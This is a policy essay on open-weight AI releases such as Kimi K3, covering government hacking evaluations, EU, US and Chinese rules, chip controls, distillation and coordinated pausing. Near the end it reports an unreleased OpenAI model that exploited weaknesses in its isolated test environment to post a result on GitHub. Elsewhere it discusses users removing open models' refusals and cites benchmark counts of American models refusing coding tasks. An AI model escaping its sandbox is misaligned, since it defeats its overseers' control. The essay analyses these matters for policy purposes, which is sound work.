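Suppose a company in Singapore with annual revenue of $1 billion trains a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 20 times the EU threshold and twice the threshold in California and New York. On 1 February 2027 it publishes the weights on its website for anyone to download, without first contacting any government. The model can complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

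The EU's rules apply because the company has offered the model to people in the EU, and the Act's recitals count a direct download as a way of putting a model on the market. The company should have notified the AI Office when it knew it would cross the threshold, probably months before the release. It should also have appointed a representative in the EU, prepared the documentation, evaluated the model and reduced its risks. In California and New York, it should have published a safety framework and a report on the model.

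The AI Office would first request information and could then fine the company up to 3 per cent of its turnover, which is $30 million. Maximum fines for three violations in each state would add $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The total of $40 million is 4 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

Whether a regulator could collect a fine depends on where the company does business. If the company earned 30 per cent of its revenue, or $300 million a year, from European customers, an order restricting the model could put some of that revenue at risk, along with later products, so the company would probably respond to the AI Office. If it had no customers, staff or property in the EU, the Commission would have nothing to seize, and courts in one country generally refuse to collect another government's fines. The American states would face the same problem, and would first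 have to persuade a judge that they had jurisdiction over a company whose only link to them was a download page.

A smaller company with revenue of $200 million would still have to report on the model and disclose critical incidents under California's SB 53, but it would not face the law's fines, which apply only to large developers. The maximum EU fine would be a larger share of its revenue than of a large developer's, because the ceiling is €15 million even when 3 per cent of turnover is much less.

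A company could also try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe from its licence and blocking European internet addresses. Law-abiding European businesses would then lose access to the model, but an attacker in Europe could still get a copy from elsewhere, and attackers in other countries would be unaffected.

None of these penalties would restore defenders' head start, which ended when the first attackers downloaded the weights. They could only make the next developer more cautious, mainly if it wanted European customers. Full compliance might not have preserved the head start either. The company could have notified the AI Office, tested the model, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, judged the remaining risk acceptable and still published the weights on the same day. Skilled users would then have removed the refusals. To preserve the head start, someone would have had to persuade or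 order the company to wait, and the two state laws give officials no power to do that. The AI Office might have tried, but only if it had learned of the model and reached a decision before 1 February.

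## Kimi K3, an open-weight release by a Chinese developer

A real release had already raised most of the problems in the Singapore example. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a technical reason for the eleven-day gap, which otherwise looks like a short staged deployment. The company was helping hosting firms and open-source software maintainers prepare to run the model.

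Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On the company's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch.

That shortage of computing helps explain why Moonshot gave the weights away. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the magazine that publishing them lets a company use servers other firms have built while still selling its own subscriptions. Withholding the weights would have lost Moonshot customers it could not serve by itself, whereas an American developer that stages a hosted model gives up some sales for a while.

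### Running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

K3 has almost 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2. It uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but a computer still has to hold all of them in memory. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than a laptop or desktop can load.

On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user described a working installation that needed two servers with a total of 16 Nvidia H200 chips, each holding about 103 gigabytes of the model. Loading took 13 minutes. The system produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request, or 147 a second when handling 54 requests at once. Nvidia (2026) tested K3 on eight of its newer GB300 chips, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service.

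Commey uses K3 as an example of a model that people can download before they can use it. If actor $i$ needs a time $\ell_i$ after the release to get the model running, and would find some other substitute at time $T_i$, the actor gains the capability at

$$\min(T_i, \ell_i).$$

Suppose a criminal group could rent suitable servers within a week, while a small hospital needed six months. At Commey's baseline rate for defenders of 0.70 a year, about 30 per cent of such hospitals would have found another substitute within those six months. The other 70 per cent would have gone almost half a year without a tool that the criminals already had.

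Hosting companies reduce this difference because they sell access to people who own no special hardware. Nvidia began offering K3 on a trial service on 20 August. Attackers can also use hosted versions, and can do so cheaply at Moonshot's prices. For an attempted network attack, 100 million tokens of input would cost about $57 if the system had already stored 90 per cent of them, the rate Moonshot reports for programming work. Output would cost another $15 per million tokens.

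K3's hardware requirements kept casual users from running it on home computers, but they were a much smaller obstacle to an organised group, which could rent bare servers and load a modified copy. An attacker who does this avoids the monitoring that a hosted version allows.

### The joint British and American assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, when K3 was still available only as a hosted service. They measured K3's skill at writing exploits with ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets towards exploiting each. The early stages involve reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the last is being able to run any code on the target.

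The testers also gave K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. The table combines their results with the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
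| Flaws on which the model reached the last stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even an unreliable attacker can be dangerous if it can keep trying. At a success rate of 10 per cent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65 per cent of the time, although early failures on a real network might alert the defenders.

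K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models. Ordinary users of those models would meet refusals that K3 users would not, so the gap in what an attacker could use was probably smaller than the gap in ability shown in the table.

The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run. The institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more tasks to estimate the other models' ability. A browser engine is also an unusually difficult target, so a model that fails to take over Chrome may do much better against an old, unpatched web server.

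### How far K3 cancelled American staging

K3 did not give the public the exploit-writing capability that Anthropic had restricted in April. Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test, while K3 took full control in none of the 41 Chrome cases. The two tests differ, but the choice of browser alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Project Glasswing's partners probably still had a substantial lead in turning flaws into attacks when Moonshot published K3's weights, 111 days after Anthropic announced the project.

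Their lead in running a whole network attack is less certain. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is not clearly better than K3's single success. Newer American models were clearly ahead of both. In Froman's (2026) interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took the joint assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind American models in hacking, which is within the range AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models.

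K3 raised the level of hacking skill that anyone could obtain permanently and without safeguards. Before July, GLM-5.2 set that level, getting on average a third of the way through the simulated attack. K3 got just over halfway. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that such progress in open-weight models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

For ordinary programming, K3 came much closer to cancelling the effect of the American companies' restrictions, which sometimes hinder legitimate users. Moonshot AI reports that on its in-house coding benchmark, Fable 5 handed 13 of the 80 tasks to a weaker model and refused another, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked 10. The benchmark includes some security tasks, which make refusals look more common than they are in everyday work. Still, a programmer who often meets such refusals has a good reason to switch to K3, even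 if Fable 5 is the better model, so American developers have a commercial reason to loosen their safeguards.

K3 was much closer to the American models in programming than in hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. The White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, whose classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable 5's answers would have few examples of such work to learn from. If this is right, classifiers on a hosted model protect it from some copying as well as from direct misuse.

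There is little evidence for this explanation. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them. Uren also notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. Writing exploits may be harder to learn than ordinary programming.

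### The Chinese rules that applied to Moonshot

China already regulated Moonshot's chatbot. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider must keep prohibited content out of its answers and act against users who break the law. If its service could influence public opinion, it must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. Human Rights in China (2026) describes extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI inside the country.

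The Measures contain much less about what happens to a model's weights. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, and a person in Brazil who runs a copy of K3 is not offering it to anyone in China. A regulator in Beijing could make Moonshot change its Chinese website but could not change the copy in Brazil. The rules also focus on the content a service shows the Chinese public, whereas foreign governments are more concerned that K3 could help someone attack a computer network.

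On 7 July, before K3 appeared, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met leading technology companies over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea to the American controls on Fable 5. Moonshot still published K3's weights 20 days after the Reuters report.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to want limits. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, points out that Americans without access to the best American models could use an open-weight Chinese model as strong as Mythos Preview to attack China. They could also attack other countries, which might then blame China for releasing the model. But cutting off foreign access completely could badly damage Chinese companies' position abroad.

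In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, and also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the remark on open source as settled policy. The 2023 Measures also commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally, and Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

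In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces even if the models were subject to the controls. According to the account, the controls would apply when a company transferred the underlying technology abroad or installed it on foreign servers.

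This distinction would suit staged deployment well. If the controls had already been in force, Moonshot could still have opened hosted access on 16 July, but it would probably have needed clearance before publishing the weights. The American testing framework, by contrast, examines closed models and exempts open-weight ones.

So far, though, the Chinese proposal does not seem to have delayed any developer. On 22 October, days after the proposal, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. It also said that companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). It is unclear whether registration involves any test of a model's hacking or biological skills. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*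 (2026) reasonably concludes that Beijing was showing it could stop the flow of open models without yet doing so.

Chinese officials announced broader plans in November for AI legislation and a set of safety standards. The standards would apply from development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), but the officials gave no timetable. A binding standard for development could apply to a model before anyone outside the company had a copy, which the 2023 Measures mostly cannot do. How much it helped staged deployment would depend on whether it required tests for dangerous abilities and whether a company had to keep the weights private if its model failed.

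### Sacks and the case against approval rules

K3 set off an argument in Washington within a day. David Sacks, still an influential adviser to Trump, wrote that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and calls for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports his warning that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules".

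His argument is strongest when a foreign developer has an equally capable model ready to publish. An American approval rule would then delay the American model without reducing the danger. American companies would lose customers to a rival that had passed no safety test, and the government would lose influence over the models people use. K3 had just taken first place in a public ranking for front-end web programming, so this was a realistic concern for that kind of work.

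No equal was available in hacking, the area where the government was most concerned. If K3 was about six months behind, a 30-day review of an American model would have taken up a sixth of that lead, leaving five months in which the review could still matter. The company could also keep developing its next model during the review. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a rule that holds models back for a year or longer, because a foreign open-weight equivalent might then be available for half of the delay.

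The dispute continued in August, when Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is a good answer to the claim that regulation must ruin an industry, but it does not address the point about foreign rivals, because a regulator can stop an unsafe foreign car at the border, whereas people can download a model's weights from abroad.

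### The industry letter

Meanwhile, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter on 24 July urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open weights. The signatories listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. According to Microsoft, more than 270 had signed by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

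The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also considered it risky to rely on a few closed models, because a break-in or hidden failure at one supplier could affect everyone who depended on it. Public weights, in their view, let many more researchers look for problems and develop safeguards.

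Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 that month supports the argument about defenders, because a rule keeping the model private would have slowed the company's investigation.

The letter also relies on a comparison with open-source software, which is less convincing. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers can publish a fix that makes users safer. But if the danger is that a model can write exploits, publishing a safer version leaves the old copies just as dangerous. Having more people search for flaws would not necessarily solve the defenders' main difficulty either, since Project Glasswing had already found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

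Many signatories also stood to gain. Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open-weight models would increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia, and that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told Fortune (2026) that he did not support a ban on Chinese models, although his colleague Ball described a world dominated by open weights as "a dystopian hellscape". These interests do not make the argument wrong, but the letter did not propose a capability level at which developers should keep their weights private.

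### Amodei's response

Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. Some critics had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights.

He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition but do little to stop attacks, since legitimate businesses are not the likely attackers. He was most concerned that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it published the weights. He proposed restricting China's access to chips, acting against large-scale distillation,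 and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thought the opposite was likely. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years, even for defenders with the same model. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions for each model, instead of assuming that openness was safe or dangerous.

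This is better than a rule for or against all open weights, because the balance between attack and defence varies by danger. But testing the model can establish only part of that balance, since it can show that a model helps people make a pathogen but not how quickly hospitals could respond.

Amodei's proposal also needs the developers it is meant to restrain to cooperate. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because China would also be a victim of them. Until China agrees, mandatory American tests would leave decisions about the next K3 to Moonshot, which is the weakness Sacks had identified. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October could let it hold back dangerous weights, but it has not committed to using them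 for that purpose.

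## Chip controls and limits on model copying as restraints on non-participants

A government that cannot make Moonshot join a testing scheme can still affect how soon the company builds its next model and who can buy it. The US government restricts Chinese developers' access to training chips, and American companies try to stop those developers from copying American models. Both efforts could lengthen the capability lag and give defenders a longer head start. US officials have also considered limiting the use of Chinese models, which would reduce what a foreign developer earns from a release that ignores American safety rules.

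### What the earlier chip controls achieved

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the best chips come from American designers, chiefly Nvidia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted China's access to them since October 2022, though its policy has shifted several times:

- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.
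- In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began to review them case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).
- In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published guidance that companies headquartered in China need licences wherever they operate. Quartz (2026) reported concern that some had bought advanced chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

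These rules covered buying chips but not renting them. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad and train a model on them without importing any. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot's attempts to do this in Europe as late as November.

According to the US government, by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 it had obtained restricted chips both by buying systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and by renting through foreign cloud services (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). McGuire told Froman that, according to the White House, the banned chips used to train K3 were in Thailand.

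Smuggling weakened the controls further. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*). If each chip and its supporting equipment used 2 kilowatts, that would be about 750,000 chips.

Chip controls did not keep Chinese developers far behind. In AISI's hacking tests, the lag of open-weight models shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 while the controls were in force. The lag might have been even shorter without them, because Chinese companies are clearly short of computing power. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that DeepSeek capped free use in November and cut off long conversations to save computing power. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market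 prices for racks of Nvidia's B300 chips had by then risen to $2.8 million.

A shortage of computing power can also work against staged deployment. Moonshot publishes its weights partly because it is short of computing power, so tighter chip controls might delay its next model but also make the company more eager to publish that model's weights.

### The November rule on rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close the rental gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also covers companies headquartered in Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as the foreign subsidiaries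 of all these companies. Officials decide applications case by case.

A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive needs a licence itself, so it cannot avoid the rule by waiting. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or risk losing access to future chips. The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

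The threshold for what counts as significant is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres networked to work as one count together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between two linked sites.

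The threshold limits training much more than use. Suppose a company had 760 H200s, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and kept them working at 40 per cent of that speed. It could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, in about four months. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters and, say, 30 trillion tokens of training data would take

$$\frac{6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13})}{760 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

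or almost two years. Running K3 once it exists takes as few as 16 H200s, about 2 per cent of the threshold. The rule could therefore seriously slow the next K3 while barely affecting anyone who runs the current one.

### How much delay the rule might cause

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The report also says the restrictions could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027.

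Doubling the time between releases would not double the capability lag. Suppose each Moonshot model matches the American leaders of $L$ months earlier, and a new one appears every $D$ months. The average wait for Moonshot to match a given American model is then

$$L + \frac{D}{2}.$$

If $L$ is six months, roughly K3's lag in hacking, lengthening the release cycle from six months to twelve raises the average wait from nine months to twelve, an increase of a third. Less computing power might also make each model weaker, which would increase $L$.

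Commey's formula for the race between defenders and adversaries shows roughly how much such a delay helps defenders. In the earlier example, adversaries needed 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, and defenders with a one-year window had a 53 per cent chance of finishing first. Adding a third to the adversaries' time raises that chance to 59 per cent. Doubling the time would raise it to 68 per cent, but the rule does little to stop adversaries from stealing weights, using another developer's model or buying hosted access.

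The forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, but the bureau may grant licences and smugglers may find new routes. Developers can make better use of the chips they have, too. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, matches models with two to three trillion. If such gains continue, a fixed limit on computing will delay developers less each year.

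China could eventually replace American chips altogether. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If so, chip controls can restrain Chinese developers for some time, though each new restriction gives them more reason to buy Chinese chips.

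### How developers copy a hosted model

A Chinese developer that is short of chips can reduce the work of training a model by distilling an American one. It writes a large set of difficult questions, sends them to the stronger model and keeps the best answers. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

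AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages, and a later project with the delivery company Meituan taught a small model to organise a team of AI agents.

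American officials are worried about copying on a much larger scale. McGuire describes developers querying a model hundreds of thousands or millions of times. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would cost only $50,000. A developer who spread the queries over 1,000 accounts would send 1,000 from each, which is hard to distinguish from a busy programmer's normal use.

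Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a rival that uses it still needs computing power to train its own model. The rival also needs access to the leading model's answers. Only about 200 organisations had been invited to use Mythos Preview by June, so a rival could not easily collect its answers without help from one of them. Restricting access in the first stage of deployment therefore protects a new capability from copying as well as misuse, until the developer opens the model to the public.

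### The dispute over distillation

In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data had contributed too.

Kimi K3 is the best-known disputed case. McGuire notes that the model often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and that its language resembles Claude Fable's. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on K3. K3 could have picked up Claude's habits from earlier Claude models, or from the many Claude answers people have posted online.

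The documents Reuters found show that Chinese researchers and companies train on American models' answers, often openly. But the documents are weak evidence that copying explains most of China's progress, because the published projects are small and many use models that were old by 2026.

The legal position is unsettled. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing systems. In July, US officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Beijing also has a reason to tolerate distillation, since a manufacturing policy that eight Chinese agencies issued in January encourages it as a way to spread AI cheaply.

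Other proposals go further than diplomatic complaints or the bipartisan bill on federal guidance. Just Security suggests that a company with a real complaint take it to the US International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the American market. McGuire doubts that anyone can fully stop distillation and would instead deny Chinese developers the computing power they need for the rest of training.

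So far, the best evidence is for the companies' own defences. One of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for delaying GLM-5.5. This is only one anonymous account, but it suggests that blocking accounts and sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum can delay a rival by months.

### Test Chinese models or restrict them

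Chip controls and blocked accounts do not affect models that are already available. After K3 appeared, US officials floated several ways to limit the use of Chinese models, including an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions, a ban on using the models in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies.

Just Security argues that developers from every country should have to pass the same tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before offering a model in the United States, and should lose access to the market if later tests reveal a serious flaw. CAISI's preliminary work on K3 indicates that testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model without much help from its developer. China would find it awkward to object, since it already screens models for political content before companies can offer them to the Chinese public.

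McGuire would restrict Chinese models because of where they come from, as the United States has done with Chinese cars and routers. He worries that they might insert weaknesses into the software they write, and that inspecting a model's weights cannot rule this out. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends gathering more evidence about the models' risks while working to weaken the Chinese companies that make them, rather than banning the models or doing nothing.

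The table compares what the main measures could reach.

| Measure | Who would lose access | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in government systems | Federal agencies | All private use |
| Ban on business with Chinese AI companies | US firms that pay for the developer's own hosted service | Use through foreign suppliers or from downloaded weights |
| Ban on hosting by US cloud companies | Customers of those companies | Use through foreign clouds or on private servers |
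| Ban on running Chinese models on US chips anywhere | Data centres that obey the ban | Hidden use, or use on other chips |
| Safety test before sale | Buyers of models that fail | Private use of the weights |

Criminal groups are the least likely to be affected by these measures. They could still run a modified copy of K3 on rented servers. McGuire himself would not punish individuals who download Chinese models. Limits on hosting would mainly hinder attackers who lack the skill or money to run such a large model themselves.

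Legitimate users would lose more. A ban on running Chinese models on American chips would probably have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Requiring models to pass a safety test might have prevented this too, because GLM-5.2's safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testers.

For open-weight models, American or Chinese, the test should concentrate on what the model can do once users have removed its refusals. CNAS cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That compliance is a serious fault in a hosted service, but it matters less in an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals anyway.

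The timing of the test is just as important. If a developer had to pass only before selling its model to American customers, Moonshot could publish the weights first and apply for approval later. Attackers could then use the model while businesses waited for the result. To protect defenders' head start, the government would have to refuse market access to any developer that published weights before completing the test. Even then, the rule would influence only companies that expected to earn more from American customers than from an immediate release.

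### Whether pressure makes agreement harder

McGuire thinks a longer American lead would make safety rules easier to adopt. While China is close behind, an American president may have to choose between restraining dangerous models and staying ahead, and Chinese developers may cut corners because they believe they can catch up. If controls pushed China further back, the United States would have time to regulate.

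The argument is plausible for American rules but much less so for an agreement with China. A government that spends years trying to weaken Moonshot will find it harder to persuade Beijing that a request to delay Moonshot's next model is about safety. Threatening to cut off American chips would also deter China less if it had already lost them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the rule on rented computing took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls persisted, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls would test relations between the two countries. Despite the controls, the leaders discussed AI safety, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

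The United States and China had made more progress towards regular contact in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a US–China AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, whose next exchange is due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at that month's summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

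The Chinese list of outcomes includes no joint testing and no limit on publishing weights. An incident channel could help the two governments respond if criminals used a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, but the criminals would already have the model. The governments would need to talk before a release to protect a head start. They could begin by giving each other 30 days' notice before a developer publishes the weights of a model above an agreed level of hacking skill. Beijing's proposed export controls might give it the legal power to do this. Washington would need a similar power over American open-weight models, which its testing framework exempts.

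A broader agreement looks unlikely for now. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

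## Proposals for one testing rule for all developers

Even if the US and Chinese governments agreed to restrain dangerous releases, developers would need a common rule. Researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed several. Most would have every developer of a sufficiently capable model submit it to the same kind of test before release. The proposals differ mainly in who runs the test and what happens to a developer whose model fails or who refuses to have it tested.

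### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that when one developer discovers a dangerous capability, all of them should stop. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside tester evaluates each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
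3. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Developers would also have to restrict similar models already on sale. They can't restrict a model once its weights are public, so participants should not publish the weights of frontier models, which no company promised in Seoul.

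If the scheme had been in force in April 2026 and Mythos Preview had failed a hacking test, Anthropic would have told OpenAI, which was about two weeks from releasing GPT-5.5. An auditor would probably have judged the two models similar based on their scores in AISI's tests, and OpenAI would have had to wait. But Anthropic would also have had to withhold Mythos Preview from the Glasswing partners until it finished its investigation, while Moonshot, outside the scheme, kept working on Kimi K3. A pause without an exception for chosen defenders can therefore use up part of their head start.

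Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model must be to fail and how to measure similarity between models. Competitors would argue especially hard about similarity because it determines which other developers lose sales.

The scheme has four versions, which rely on increasingly strong pressure:

| Version | Who tests | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
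| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | Each developer's agreement with the auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | The law, with fines | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought voluntary pausing would be the easiest version to achieve but the least useful. They doubted that companies would sign a binding agreement, and noted that a company could pay the penalty and carry on. They considered a mutual auditor especially promising because one organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer and could see whether developers had really stopped. If each developer chose its own auditor, a developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance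 to catch up.

### Which parts companies and governments have tried

Testing is now routine, and OpenAI has paused on its own more than once. Before its two training pauses, it suspended deployment of an unreleased model it was testing internally. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes how the model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its isolated test environment to post a result on GitHub. OpenAI then built safeguards to detect such behaviour, much as the fourth step of coordinated pausing requires.

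Other developers are not known to have joined in, and nothing published about the Frontier Model Forum's agreement would require its members to.

The US government came close to required pausing in June, when it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alaga and Schuett had suggested that regulators might use existing powers this way. But the government restricted only Anthropic's models, although GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Under coordinated pausing, officials would have had to consider whether those models needed restrictions too.

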